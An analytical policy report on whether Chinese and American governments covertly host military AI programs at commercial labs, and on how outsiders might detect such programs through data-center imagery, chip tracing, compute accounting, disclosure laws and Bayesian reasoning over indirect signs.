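DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. A defense contractor can copy a model onto a military server, connect it to military documents and fine-tune it on military data. The developer need not sign a contract, provide support or know about it. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a May 2026 request that required four Chinese model families to run on an internal military network with no internet access. The developers could not see how the PLA used their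 models on such a network, just as Anthropic cannot see what users type into Claude Gov.

American businesses obtain the same models in the same way. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs a customized Qwen on computers in the United States and has not paid or made a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. Recorded Future (2025), a company that studies security threats, judged that the foreign models the PLA had used for intelligence work very likely included some from Meta and OpenAI. That use does not show that Meta works for the Chinese military, and a tender that names DeepSeek's model is likewise evidence about the buyer rather than about DeepSeek.

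A contractor may still host a capability program, for instance if the PLA pays it to turn a DeepSeek model into a system for controlling groups of drones. DeepSeek would become a host only if its own staff, computers or unreleased models were involved. Good evidence of such involvement might be a contract with DeepSeek as the supplier, its engineers working at a military site, or a version of its model trained on data that only the PLA holds.

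iFlytek Digital comes closer to this description than DeepSeek does, because it wins military contracts in its own name. The titles of those contracts suggest development as well as sales. They are also public, so they resemble acknowledged defense work more than a secret program.

### American allegations and the replies

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this went beyond open access to its models. Reuters' *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* also reports the official's claims that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and was mentioned in more than 150 procurement records. The official was anonymous and published no documents. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and DeepSeek did not answer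 its questions about privacy and chips.

If the official was right about the services, DeepSeek has worked directly for the military. The claim is too vague to show what kind of work it was, because "technology services" could include both helping an institute install a model and training a secret one.

The US government has not treated DeepSeek consistently. An interagency panel approved adding it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In October 2026, Washington banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies for reasons including its servers in China and the risk that the Chinese government could obtain sensitive data, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). These reasons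 concern users' data and would apply even to a Chinese company that had never done military work. The Chinese government criticized the ban, according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (ABC News, 2026).

The main allegation against Alibaba, from a White House memo described by the *Financial Times* in November 2025, is that it gave technical support to Chinese military operations against American targets and handed customer data to the authorities and the PLA. The newspaper could not verify this. AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025) quotes the company calling the claims "completely false" and blaming a rogue voice that wanted to undermine a trade deal. China's embassy said the government would never require companies to provide data located abroad in violation of local laws, but this denial does not cover data or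 engineering work inside China.

In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, and Alibaba sued. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon based the listing on Alibaba's alleged affiliations with the government commission that manages state-owned assets and with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba replied that it had no relationship with the commission and that every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules, writing in its complaint that "a regulator is not an affiliate." The company also told reporters that it was not part of any military-civil fusion strategy, according to CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*.

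American law counts affiliation with the ministry as a contribution to military-civil fusion, so a company can qualify for the list without anyone showing that it built something for the PLA. In October 2026, a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government to stop enforcing a related rule that barred the Pentagon from doing business with firms that lobby for Alibaba (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*, 2026). The order did not address whether Alibaba is a military company.

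The most specific recent allegation concerns Zhipu, a Beijing developer already on the Entity List. Two House committees reported in November 2026 that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. IANS notes that their report did not describe what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have commissioned a secret model, asked for help with a model they had downloaded, or come to check the company's security.

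### Arms of the state, or an uneven purchasing policy

Many American politicians regard private Chinese AI firms as arms of the state. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in a statement (*Moolenaar*, 2025) that Alibaba "has no choice" but to give the party sensitive customer data and information about software flaws, or it would suffer as its co-founder Jack Ma had. Ma criticized financial regulators in October 2020. Within days they halted a huge share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and the following year the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

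Ma's experience is good evidence that even the richest Chinese entrepreneurs cannot defy the leadership, but it does not show what the leadership asks of AI companies. Moolenaar's argument applies equally to every company in China, including those that have never had a military customer, so it is not evidence that any particular one is doing secret work.

Others see fusion as a purchasing policy with mixed results. McFaul and colleagues found that private vendors still face high barriers and that state firms remain protected, especially in the market for major weapons. They could not tell whether fusion had caused the rise in private suppliers, because China's private technology sector was booming in the same years. The PLA's use of DeepSeek through small contractors also looks more like ordinary purchasing than companies taking orders from the state. China's leaders may not even want what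 a secret frontier program would produce. Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

The best-documented official instructions to AI developers also favor openness. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's State Council directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, which the committee considers a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But publishing a model's weights gives the PLA no exclusive advantage, because the American military can download them too. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would be more consistent with wanting to keep a capability for itself.

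The purchasing-policy reading fits the everyday evidence better, but most of that evidence comes from published contracts, which are very unlikely to reveal a secret order. A hosted program would need the cooperation of only one capable company, even if the national policy worked poorly, and senior officials could probably get that cooperation if they wanted it enough. The risk at any one leading lab is therefore real even if military-civil fusion is uneven and overstated as a general description of Chinese business.

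Some of the dangers American analysts describe do not depend on state direction. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that assessed seven leading Chinese developers, argues that wide use of their systems creates openings for Chinese intelligence even if the Chinese government does nothing. This risk may be a good reason to avoid the systems, but it is not evidence of a capability program.

### Secret development at the leading labs

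The Chinese record clearly shows military use of commercial models, by the standard applied to American companies. It also shows published development work, such as contracts for custom decision-support systems, and some of this work probably counts as hosted programs. The published examples are small, and most of the hosts are contractors, not the labs that train China's best models.

No public document shows an unacknowledged development project at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. The anonymous official's claim about DeepSeek, the memo about Alibaba and the visits to Zhipu point to possible direct cooperation, which is more than officials have alleged about most Chinese developers. But none of this evidence mentions a model that a company trained for the PLA. The visits to Zhipu, whose content is unknown, do not prove that it has a secret project, just as the Pentagon's right to brief OpenAI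 on military missions does not prove that OpenAI has one.

There is also no evidence that a Chinese lab's ordinary business serves as cover for a government program. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models. Commercial work is therefore the obvious explanation for the chips and engineers at those labs, as it is at American companies.

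This lack of evidence means less in China than in the United States. The American record includes court filings, leaked disputes and contracts that journalists obtained by suing the government. A Chinese reporter could not realistically sue the PLA for its contracts, and an executive who rejected a secret request would be unlikely to say so publicly. But American intelligence agencies watch Chinese labs closely, and officials have publicized accusations about smuggled chips and copied models. They might also publicize a secret military model if they found one, unless doing so would expose a source. The House investigation has a classified annex, so the American government may know more than it has made public.

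A Chinese cyber unit may also need a secret program less than it once did. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Zhipu had published the model's weights, so the PLA could build on it without asking Zhipu for anything, and anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could remove its safeguards.

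## What outsiders can detect

An observer who suspects a secret AI program might look for an undeclared data center or for undeclared use of a known one. Satellite images and sales records can help find a hidden data center, but they reveal very little about undeclared use. A hosted program would most likely take that second form, because a commercial company's chips are already in known buildings for legitimate reasons.

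### Hidden data centers

A large AI data center is easy to spot because it has to get rid of so much heat. The research group Epoch AI recognizes one from above by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation, according to its *Methodology*. In one case, Epoch's researchers knew only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Local permits often add detail, since diesel backup generators normally need an air-quality permit that lists their number and power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check, because permits and company statements are not reliable enough alone.

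Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that when the group launched its database in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, or around 15 percent. The group's June 2026 analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, put the share at 26 percent at the end of March. It reached 44 percent across 86 sites in September (Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives both figures) and 46 percent on December 3, though Epoch AI thinks the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent.

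The other half may be missing for reasons other than secrecy. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports or company announcements, leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and gives priority to large ones. Its coverage is also much thinner in some countries than in others. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which displays Epoch AI's data, counted only three Chinese sites among the 86. The database therefore shows how well outsiders can map data centers whose owners mostly aren't hiding them.

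*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. A site of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. This combination looks odd because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site of about 1 megawatt can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with a hundred chips fits into a shipping container.

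The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite pictures. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew only 3.2 megawatts. The real limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, or lower for an intelligence agency with better pictures. Some larger sites may also escape notice. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. The group expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

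Small sites are hard to detect by other methods too. A data center draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 mining sites. An owner who generates power on site can also keep that power use out of the utility's records. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but only if someone already suspects the site and places the sensors nearby.

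All these limits assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They call this very uncertain. No public test has involved a data center that someone was trying to disguise.

### Missing chips

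Searching for chips may work better than searching for buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the machines needed to produce them, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this approach partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. A search for very large buildings could miss a run split among many medium-sized ones.

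Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, counting in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. They also say that Epoch AI has located the sites of 15 percent of the total, but that figure is a share of the smaller stock of November 2025. Of the 4.5 million they count as untraced, 1.12 million belong to buyers in China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that more work could identify many of these owners, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, which is their rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

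That limit may be too low, because an owner's name doesn't prove where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies mainly on the sales chipmakers report, and the first buyer may be a firm that assembles servers. Its total for China leaves out smuggled chips, some of which presumably still appear in the records under whoever bought them legally. The records are most informative about the biggest companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

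Smuggling provides the best real-world evidence of how much computing can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing. Public allegations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China.

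Arithmetic similar to that which weakened Iraq's cover story at Al Hakam also exposed a discrepancy at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that they went to China, and nobody has published their location. This method can therefore show that chips are missing without showing where they are or what they are used for.

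The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the share that investigators have discovered. Epoch AI assumes investigators have found about a quarter of it, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. A separate estimate based on sellers inside China gave a similar total. Even so, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes public estimates of the country's computing as reliable only to within a factor of ten, because smuggling is hard to observe and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

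The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in July 2026 how much computing China could hide before an agreement with the United States to control AI. It put an 80 percent probability on a Chinese diversion effort being able to obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The group assumes that China starts a year before the agreement, that both the diversion and the American response are competent, and that the United States carries out the policies the group recommends.

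Those policies include a great deal of cooperation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, finding about 98.5 percent. An observer today has no such access and would probably do worse. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

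A small percentage could still be a lot of computing power. In the group's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the group's range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Koopmanschap and Barten's view that 100,000 would be difficult to hide was about a single site, whereas a state could spread its chips over many.

Every method described so far could work perfectly and still miss a secret program hosted by a company. The company has much less reason to move chips out of sight than a state that expects inspectors, because it can leave its chips where they are and record them correctly as its own.

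### Secret work in a known data center

Outsiders can learn a lot about a data center without learning what it is used for. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how analysts studied Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They used colored blurs on the moving fans, cars parked outside and water vapor above the cooling towers to judge when its buildings began operating. They estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026, about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, and used a local government announcement to help predict when the next building would open. None of this evidence shows whether the chips are training a commercial translation model or one for the Chinese army.

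Estimates of a single site's power, like estimates of a company's whole fleet, are too rough to reveal a diversion of 3 percent. Epoch AI expects single-site estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

Outsiders often can't tell who is using the chips either. Epoch AI's ownership figures list rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and the agreements that determine which AI company uses which building are often secret. Even the cloud company would have no reason to question a large job from a customer that runs large jobs all year.

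*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to check what AI chips are being used for. An inspector would have to confirm that a developer's declared jobs were what it said they were, then check whether any computing capacity was left for undeclared work.

Scher and Thiergart describe this check as compute accounting. The data center records what its chips did and for how long. The inspector verifies the entries, adds up the chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and compares the sum with the total the site could have supplied. For example, 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verified jobs used 71 million, any secret run could have used at most one million, the output of about 1,400 chips running all month.

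The developer could disguise a secret run by entering it in the register as an ordinary job. To catch this, the inspector could repeat part of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The inspector would take one of these copies, train it further with the code and data that the developer claims to have used, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. Checking a few randomly chosen stretches would take much less computation than repeating the whole run, and the developer wouldn't know in advance which stretches the inspector would check.

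A developer could also cheat more subtly by reporting a real job but exaggerating the computing it needed, then using the difference for secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how efficiently the job should have run and comparing that estimate with measurements from sensors inside the data center, such as power meters. They list making this estimate among the unsolved technical problems, along with detecting code and data designed to fool the repeat test.

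To rule out a secret run on 3 percent of a company's fleet, an inspector would also need to account for more than 97 percent of its chip-hours. Data centers normally have much more slack than that. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which covered 96 sites in late November 2026, says their average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A company could report some of a secret run's hours as idle, and only someone with sensors near the chips could contradict it.

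### The access an inspector would need

These checks require the company's code, training data and saved weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. The inspector would therefore have to repeat the work on computers that both sides trusted not to leak. Baker and colleagues list such computers among the things that still need to be built. They also describe security features inside chips and devices that intercept data passing between chips, but think a determined state could probably get around these until the technology improves. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about physical inspections, which could start immediately if the country let inspectors in to count chips and install cameras.

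No treaty gives inspectors this access to AI companies, and journalists and academics cannot demand it. If a government ran a secret program at one of its own companies, foreign inspectors would need that same government's permission to enter. It could let them inspect everything except its classified networks. Amazon's planned expansion for the US government would have room for roughly a million H100-equivalents, so an agreement that excluded even part of it could leave enough computing for a large secret run.

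Even with access, outsiders could not always tell what a model was for. If a company trained a hacking model and declared the work as security research, the register would still balance and the repeat test would still succeed. Only the data and practice tasks might show that the model was meant for one foreign target.

The table compares what each kind of observer could plausibly learn.

| | The public | A rival intelligence service | An inspector with access |
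|---|---|---|---|
| Large, openly built data center | Location and rough capacity | The same, often with better pictures | Number and type of chips |
| Hidden site below 10 megawatts | Probably nothing | Possibly its location, from an informant, hacking or purchase records | Little, unless a tip or missing chips lead there |
| Who uses the chips | Often unknown | Possible to learn from stolen contracts or bills | Known if the register is accurate |
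| Secret run on 3 percent of a fleet | Nothing without a leak | Detectable from inside the company | Detectable if the accounting is precise enough |
| Purpose of a model | Company statements and leaks | Stolen plans or an informant on the project | Sometimes clear from its data and tests |

Most of a rival intelligence service's advantage over the public comes from informants and hacking. A stolen job schedule could reveal more about undeclared use than satellite pictures would. Baker and colleagues note that states have long used such methods, which may not require the other side's cooperation, but they consider it unclear how well the methods work. The public record can't settle this, because an agency that found a secret program might stay silent to protect its source.

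Agencies' disclosures can be incomplete. The House committees' account of the military visits to Zhipu, for example, left out what the visitors discussed. An intelligence service that had recruited someone who was present would know much more.

### Contracts, job advertisements and whistleblowers

Procurement records can reveal open purchases and acknowledged work, but they are almost useless for finding an unacknowledged project because they leave out classified contracts, as the Georgetown data on Chinese military purchasing does. A search that finds nothing is therefore very weak evidence that no such project exists.

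Job advertisements are slightly better evidence because a company has to find staff somewhere. An advertisement for an engineer with a Top Secret clearance and experience training models on thousands of chips would be more interesting than one for a salesperson with the same clearance, because it might mean that the company planned to train models on a classified network, not just install them there. But the company could explain the advertisement by pointing to its announced government work, or it could staff a small secret team from its existing employees without advertising.

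Outsiders can sometimes detect a secret program when researchers suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The same clue would be much weaker at an AI company today, because leading developers already keep most of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, and a researcher who stops publishing may have joined one of them.

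Whistleblowers are the most promising source of information about undeclared use because they may know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Their caution seems right for a hosted program, which could use a small team that had chosen to work on it. A larger program, or one that deceived its own engineers about the purpose, would be more exposed to whistleblowing.

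The proposed whistleblower programs would let staff report violations confidentially to inspectors, with protection against retaliation by their own government. No such arrangement exists for AI. An American engineer on a classified project can lawfully complain to an inspector general or to members of Congress cleared for the subject, but may not tell the public. The complaint might stop an unlawful project without outsiders learning it existed. A Chinese engineer has no realistic way to report a state secret to anyone independent of the state.

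### Disclosure laws and their exemptions

Financial reports are unlikely to reveal a hosted program. American accounting rules require a publicly traded company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10 percent of its revenue, and they count the federal government as a single customer. A $130 million payment, roughly the cost of a 90-day run on 30,000 chips, would reach that threshold by itself only at a company with revenue of $1.3 billion or less. A larger company could report the payment only as part of its total government or business sales.

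Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must answer more specific questions. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the computing for later modifications. The 30,000-chip run would use about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained from scratch in that run would fall just below the threshold. A secret version of an existing frontier model would normally remain above it.

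The law requires developers of covered models to publish a report when they make a new or substantially modified version available to a third party. The definition of a third party doesn't exclude government agencies, so on a plain reading, a company that secretly adapted a frontier model for the National Security Agency would have to publish a report when it delivered the model.

The exemptions remove most of that protection. The company may redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law, and it must explain the redactions only as far as secrecy allows. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency could probably use the contract's terms to prevent publication. Large developers must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries might cover an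 unreleased model, but they are confidential, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the act. An engineer who merely objected to a secret intelligence project might not qualify, and the state law does not permit anyone to disclose classified information.

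Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Under that reporting rule, a developer would have nothing to report about a secret program that never had a serious incident. The law also lets developers withhold information that federal law protects, which would include classified details of a government contract.

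The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The 30,000-chip run would use about nine times that amount. Providers must notify the European Commission of such models, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. But these duties apply only to models placed on the EU market, so an American company could train a model solely for the Pentagon without triggering them.

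The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. A system sold for both civilian and military use remains covered. The Commission can therefore question a company about the model it sells to European businesses, but would generally have no right to examine a separate version built only for a defense ministry.

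## What commercial activity can say about a government's intentions

Outsiders who cannot read classified contracts or computer logs have to judge a possible hosted program by indirect signs, and nearly all of those signs have ordinary explanations. It is harder to show from them that a government has access to a capability than that the capability exists, harder still to show that the government directs the work, and hardest to show that it intends a particular use.

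### Four conclusions

Commercial activity is good evidence that a capability exists. Companies publish test results and sell access, so outsiders can often try a model themselves. Every government could learn from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview that a model could now find flaws in the main operating systems. The evidence is weaker for a model that never leaves the company, though a strong public model suggests that its developer could build a better private one.

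Contracts, court filings and approvals for classified networks are good evidence that a government has access to a company's AI models. If a developer has published a model's weights, little evidence is needed, because any army can download them. But a contract seldom shows what an agency does with a model, and the company may not know either.

To show that a government directs the work, an observer needs evidence of who set the goal, who supplied the money and data, and who could have stopped the project. A contract that lists what the company must build would help, as would proof that its engineers had trained a model on data only the state holds. The Pentagon's drone-swarm challenge is a public example, because the Pentagon chose the goal and provided the money. A large data center is almost no evidence of direction, because a company would build one for its customers anyway.

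Most evidence of how a government intends to use a model is in its internal orders, war plans and exercises. A model that finds software flaws can help an agency repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and the company's activity looks the same in both cases. Intentions can also change long after the company has delivered the model. Training a model on a replica of one country's telephone exchanges would be unusually strong evidence that the country is a target, but even that could be meant to test an ally's defenses.

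A government can also plan an attack with a model it bought. Evidence of a hostile plan therefore doesn't establish that a company hosts a government program, or vice versa.

An analyst who makes several of these claims at once has to multiply their probabilities. Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that an agency has access to a hacking model. The analyst also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an agency with access directed the model's development, and a 30 percent chance that an agency that directed it did so to attack one particular country. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 5 percent.

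### A worked example

Bayesian updating is a method for revising an estimate, here the probability that a program exists, when new evidence arrives. The observer divides the probability of seeing a sign if a program exists by the probability of seeing it if none exists. This likelihood ratio raises the estimate if it is above 1, lowers it if it is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if it is exactly 1.

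Suppose an observer starts with a 10 percent estimate that a certain AI company hosts a secret program. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 would have a program and 900 wouldn't. The observer then learns that the company has a public defense contract. If 95 percent of companies with a program have such a contract, and 70 percent of the others do too, then 95 companies with a program and 630 without one would have contracts. The estimate rises to 95 out of 725, or about 13 percent.

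Two more signs follow. Several senior researchers drop out of public view, and then a year passes without any leak about a secret program.

| Sign | Probability with a program | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 10% |
| Public defense contract | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 13% |
| Senior researchers leave public view | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 27% |
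| A year without leaks | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 21% |

The calculation is quicker in odds. A 10 percent estimate means odds of 1 to 9, and each sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

(1/9) × (0.95/0.70) × (0.50/0.20) × (0.70/0.98) ≈ 0.27

Odds of 0.27 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.27 divided by 1.27, or about 21 percent. The observer now thinks a program is twice as likely as before, but still unlikely.

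The contract is very weak evidence of a secret program because most leading companies have such contracts. A year without leaks is only modest evidence against a program, since the example assumes that most programs would go a year without leaking. A second year without leaks would be weaker evidence, because a program that has stayed secret for a year is probably well run.

A leak would have changed the estimate far more. On the same assumptions, 30 percent of programs leak within a year, while only 2 percent of innocent companies face a similar story. Such a story is therefore 15 times as likely if a program exists, and it would raise the estimate from 27 to 85 percent. This result depends on how often innocent companies attract such stories. If 15 percent of them attracted a convincing rumor each year, the same story would raise the estimate only to 43 percent.

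### Linked and staged signs

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent of each other, both if a program exists and if none does. In practice, signs often share a cause. For example, a company with a public defense contract may move senior researchers to acknowledged classified work, where they stop publishing. If senior researchers disappear from view at 40 percent of companies that have such a contract but no program, instead of 20 percent, the ratio for that sign falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and the final estimate is 12 percent.

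Counting the same evidence more than once can cause a larger error. Three newspapers may report the same departures, each quoting a different former colleague. An observer who treats the three stories as separate signs multiplies the odds by 2.5 three times, or by about 16 in total, when the departures justify multiplying by 2.5 only once.

Governments and companies can also fake or hide signs of a program. A state that knows analysts track publications can have researchers on a secret program keep speaking at conferences. A company may hint at secret government work to impress investors, and a government may want a rival to believe in a program that doesn't exist. If either side can produce or suppress a sign at will, the sign's likelihood ratio moves toward 1 and the observer should mostly ignore it.

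| Change to the example | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Open defense work also takes researchers out of view | 12% |
| The researchers' absence tells nothing because anyone could stage it | 10% |
| The observer counts the same departures three times | 63% |
| The observer starts at 1 percent | 2% |
| The observer starts at 34 percent | 56% |

The best evidence is hard to fake and has few other explanations. A company can easily cancel a few conference talks, but faking a signed contract, a set of training data and an engineer willing to testify about both would be much harder.

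### Choosing a starting estimate

The last two rows of the table show that the starting estimate can matter more than all three signs together. Nobody has a good count of secret AI programs on which to base that estimate. UNSCOM's monitoring in Iraq offers a rough comparison. Five of 79 sites with biological capability, or 6 percent, had played a significant part in the weapons program. But Iraq was already known to have had such a program, so the figure would be a poor guide to companies elsewhere.

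The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, has produced the most relevant forecast. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop that the institute held with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The participants assumed that the first AI system able to make leading AI research teams ten times faster would be built in the United States by the end of 2035. They then estimated the probability that a government-led project would build it.

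The participants' median estimates averaged 34 percent, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. The institute also showed them 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of past AI developments, so the choice of comparison matters greatly. Most participants' final estimates were close to their initial ones.

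It would be a mistake to use 34 percent as the probability of a covert program. The workshop's definition requires the government to decide when development starts and stops and to acquire the finished system, but the project could be entirely public. Much of the estimate also covers arrangements other than a single company hosting the work:

| Form of government-led project | Estimate |
|---|---|
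| A consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A private project nationalized midway | 4% |
| One private company under legal compulsion | 3% |

A contract or legal order with one company accounts for 12 of the 34 percentage points, and a consortium might add more. But the estimate leaves out most of the programs a secretive agency might want, including a model trained to break into one country's networks and a secret system that came second. The forecast also covers the years up to 2035 and assumes that someone in the United States reaches the tenfold threshold. The chance that a particular company hosts a secret program today could be much lower than 34 percent, and the chance that some agency somewhere runs a small one could be higher.

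The workshop is more useful as evidence about government direction. Informed people thought it quite possible that Washington would lead such a project, though four of them expected it to let companies lead. An observer can reasonably conclude that a hosted program is too plausible to dismiss, then check whether that conclusion holds for several starting estimates. In the example, observers who start at 1 percent and 34 percent still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence.

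### Common signs and their ordinary explanations

Secrecy is the most obvious sign of a government program, but one of the least informative. AI companies have commercial reasons to be secretive, so a high level of secrecy is about as likely without a program as with one. A sudden change is more informative, for instance if a company that used to describe its work on satellite images stopped mentioning it. But the company may have found a profitable product or dropped the research.

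Hiring cleared staff is weak evidence of an undisclosed government program, because announced government work explains most of it, and companies also recruit former intelligence officers to guard against spies or to sell to their former agencies. Hiring people with expertise that no commercial customer needs would be stronger evidence. For example, a company that recruited four specialists in one foreign navy's radio procedures might have trouble explaining why, unless it had also announced a contract with naval intelligence.

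Unexplained purchases of growth medium helped expose the Al Hakam plant, but nobody can estimate an AI company's computing needs as confidently as inspectors estimated how much medium the plant needed. Experiments use a lot of computing, some training runs fail, and companies rent capacity before they have customers for it, so a gap between spending and visible products is normal. A payment from an unnamed customer would be stronger evidence of a government program, though many private customers also want confidentiality.

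Companies withhold finished models because they are still testing them, because the models cost too much to run, or because the models could help criminals. It would be more suspicious if a company turned down obvious revenue for a year while giving one agency sole use of a model. That would be good evidence of special access, but the company might have built the model for its own reasons before the agency got involved.

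Several weak signs can add up if they are independent. Four signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise a 10 percent estimate to about 19 percent. But a company that openly expands its defense business is likely to become more secretive, hire staff with security clearances, spend more and hold back some models. If that expansion explains all four signs, an observer should count them roughly as one, which raises the estimate to only about 12 percent.

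### The Super Intelligence Office

In November 2026, the Pentagon's main AI office removed information from its website and changed its name from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to the Department of War Super Intelligence Office. The new name took effect on November 13. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption.

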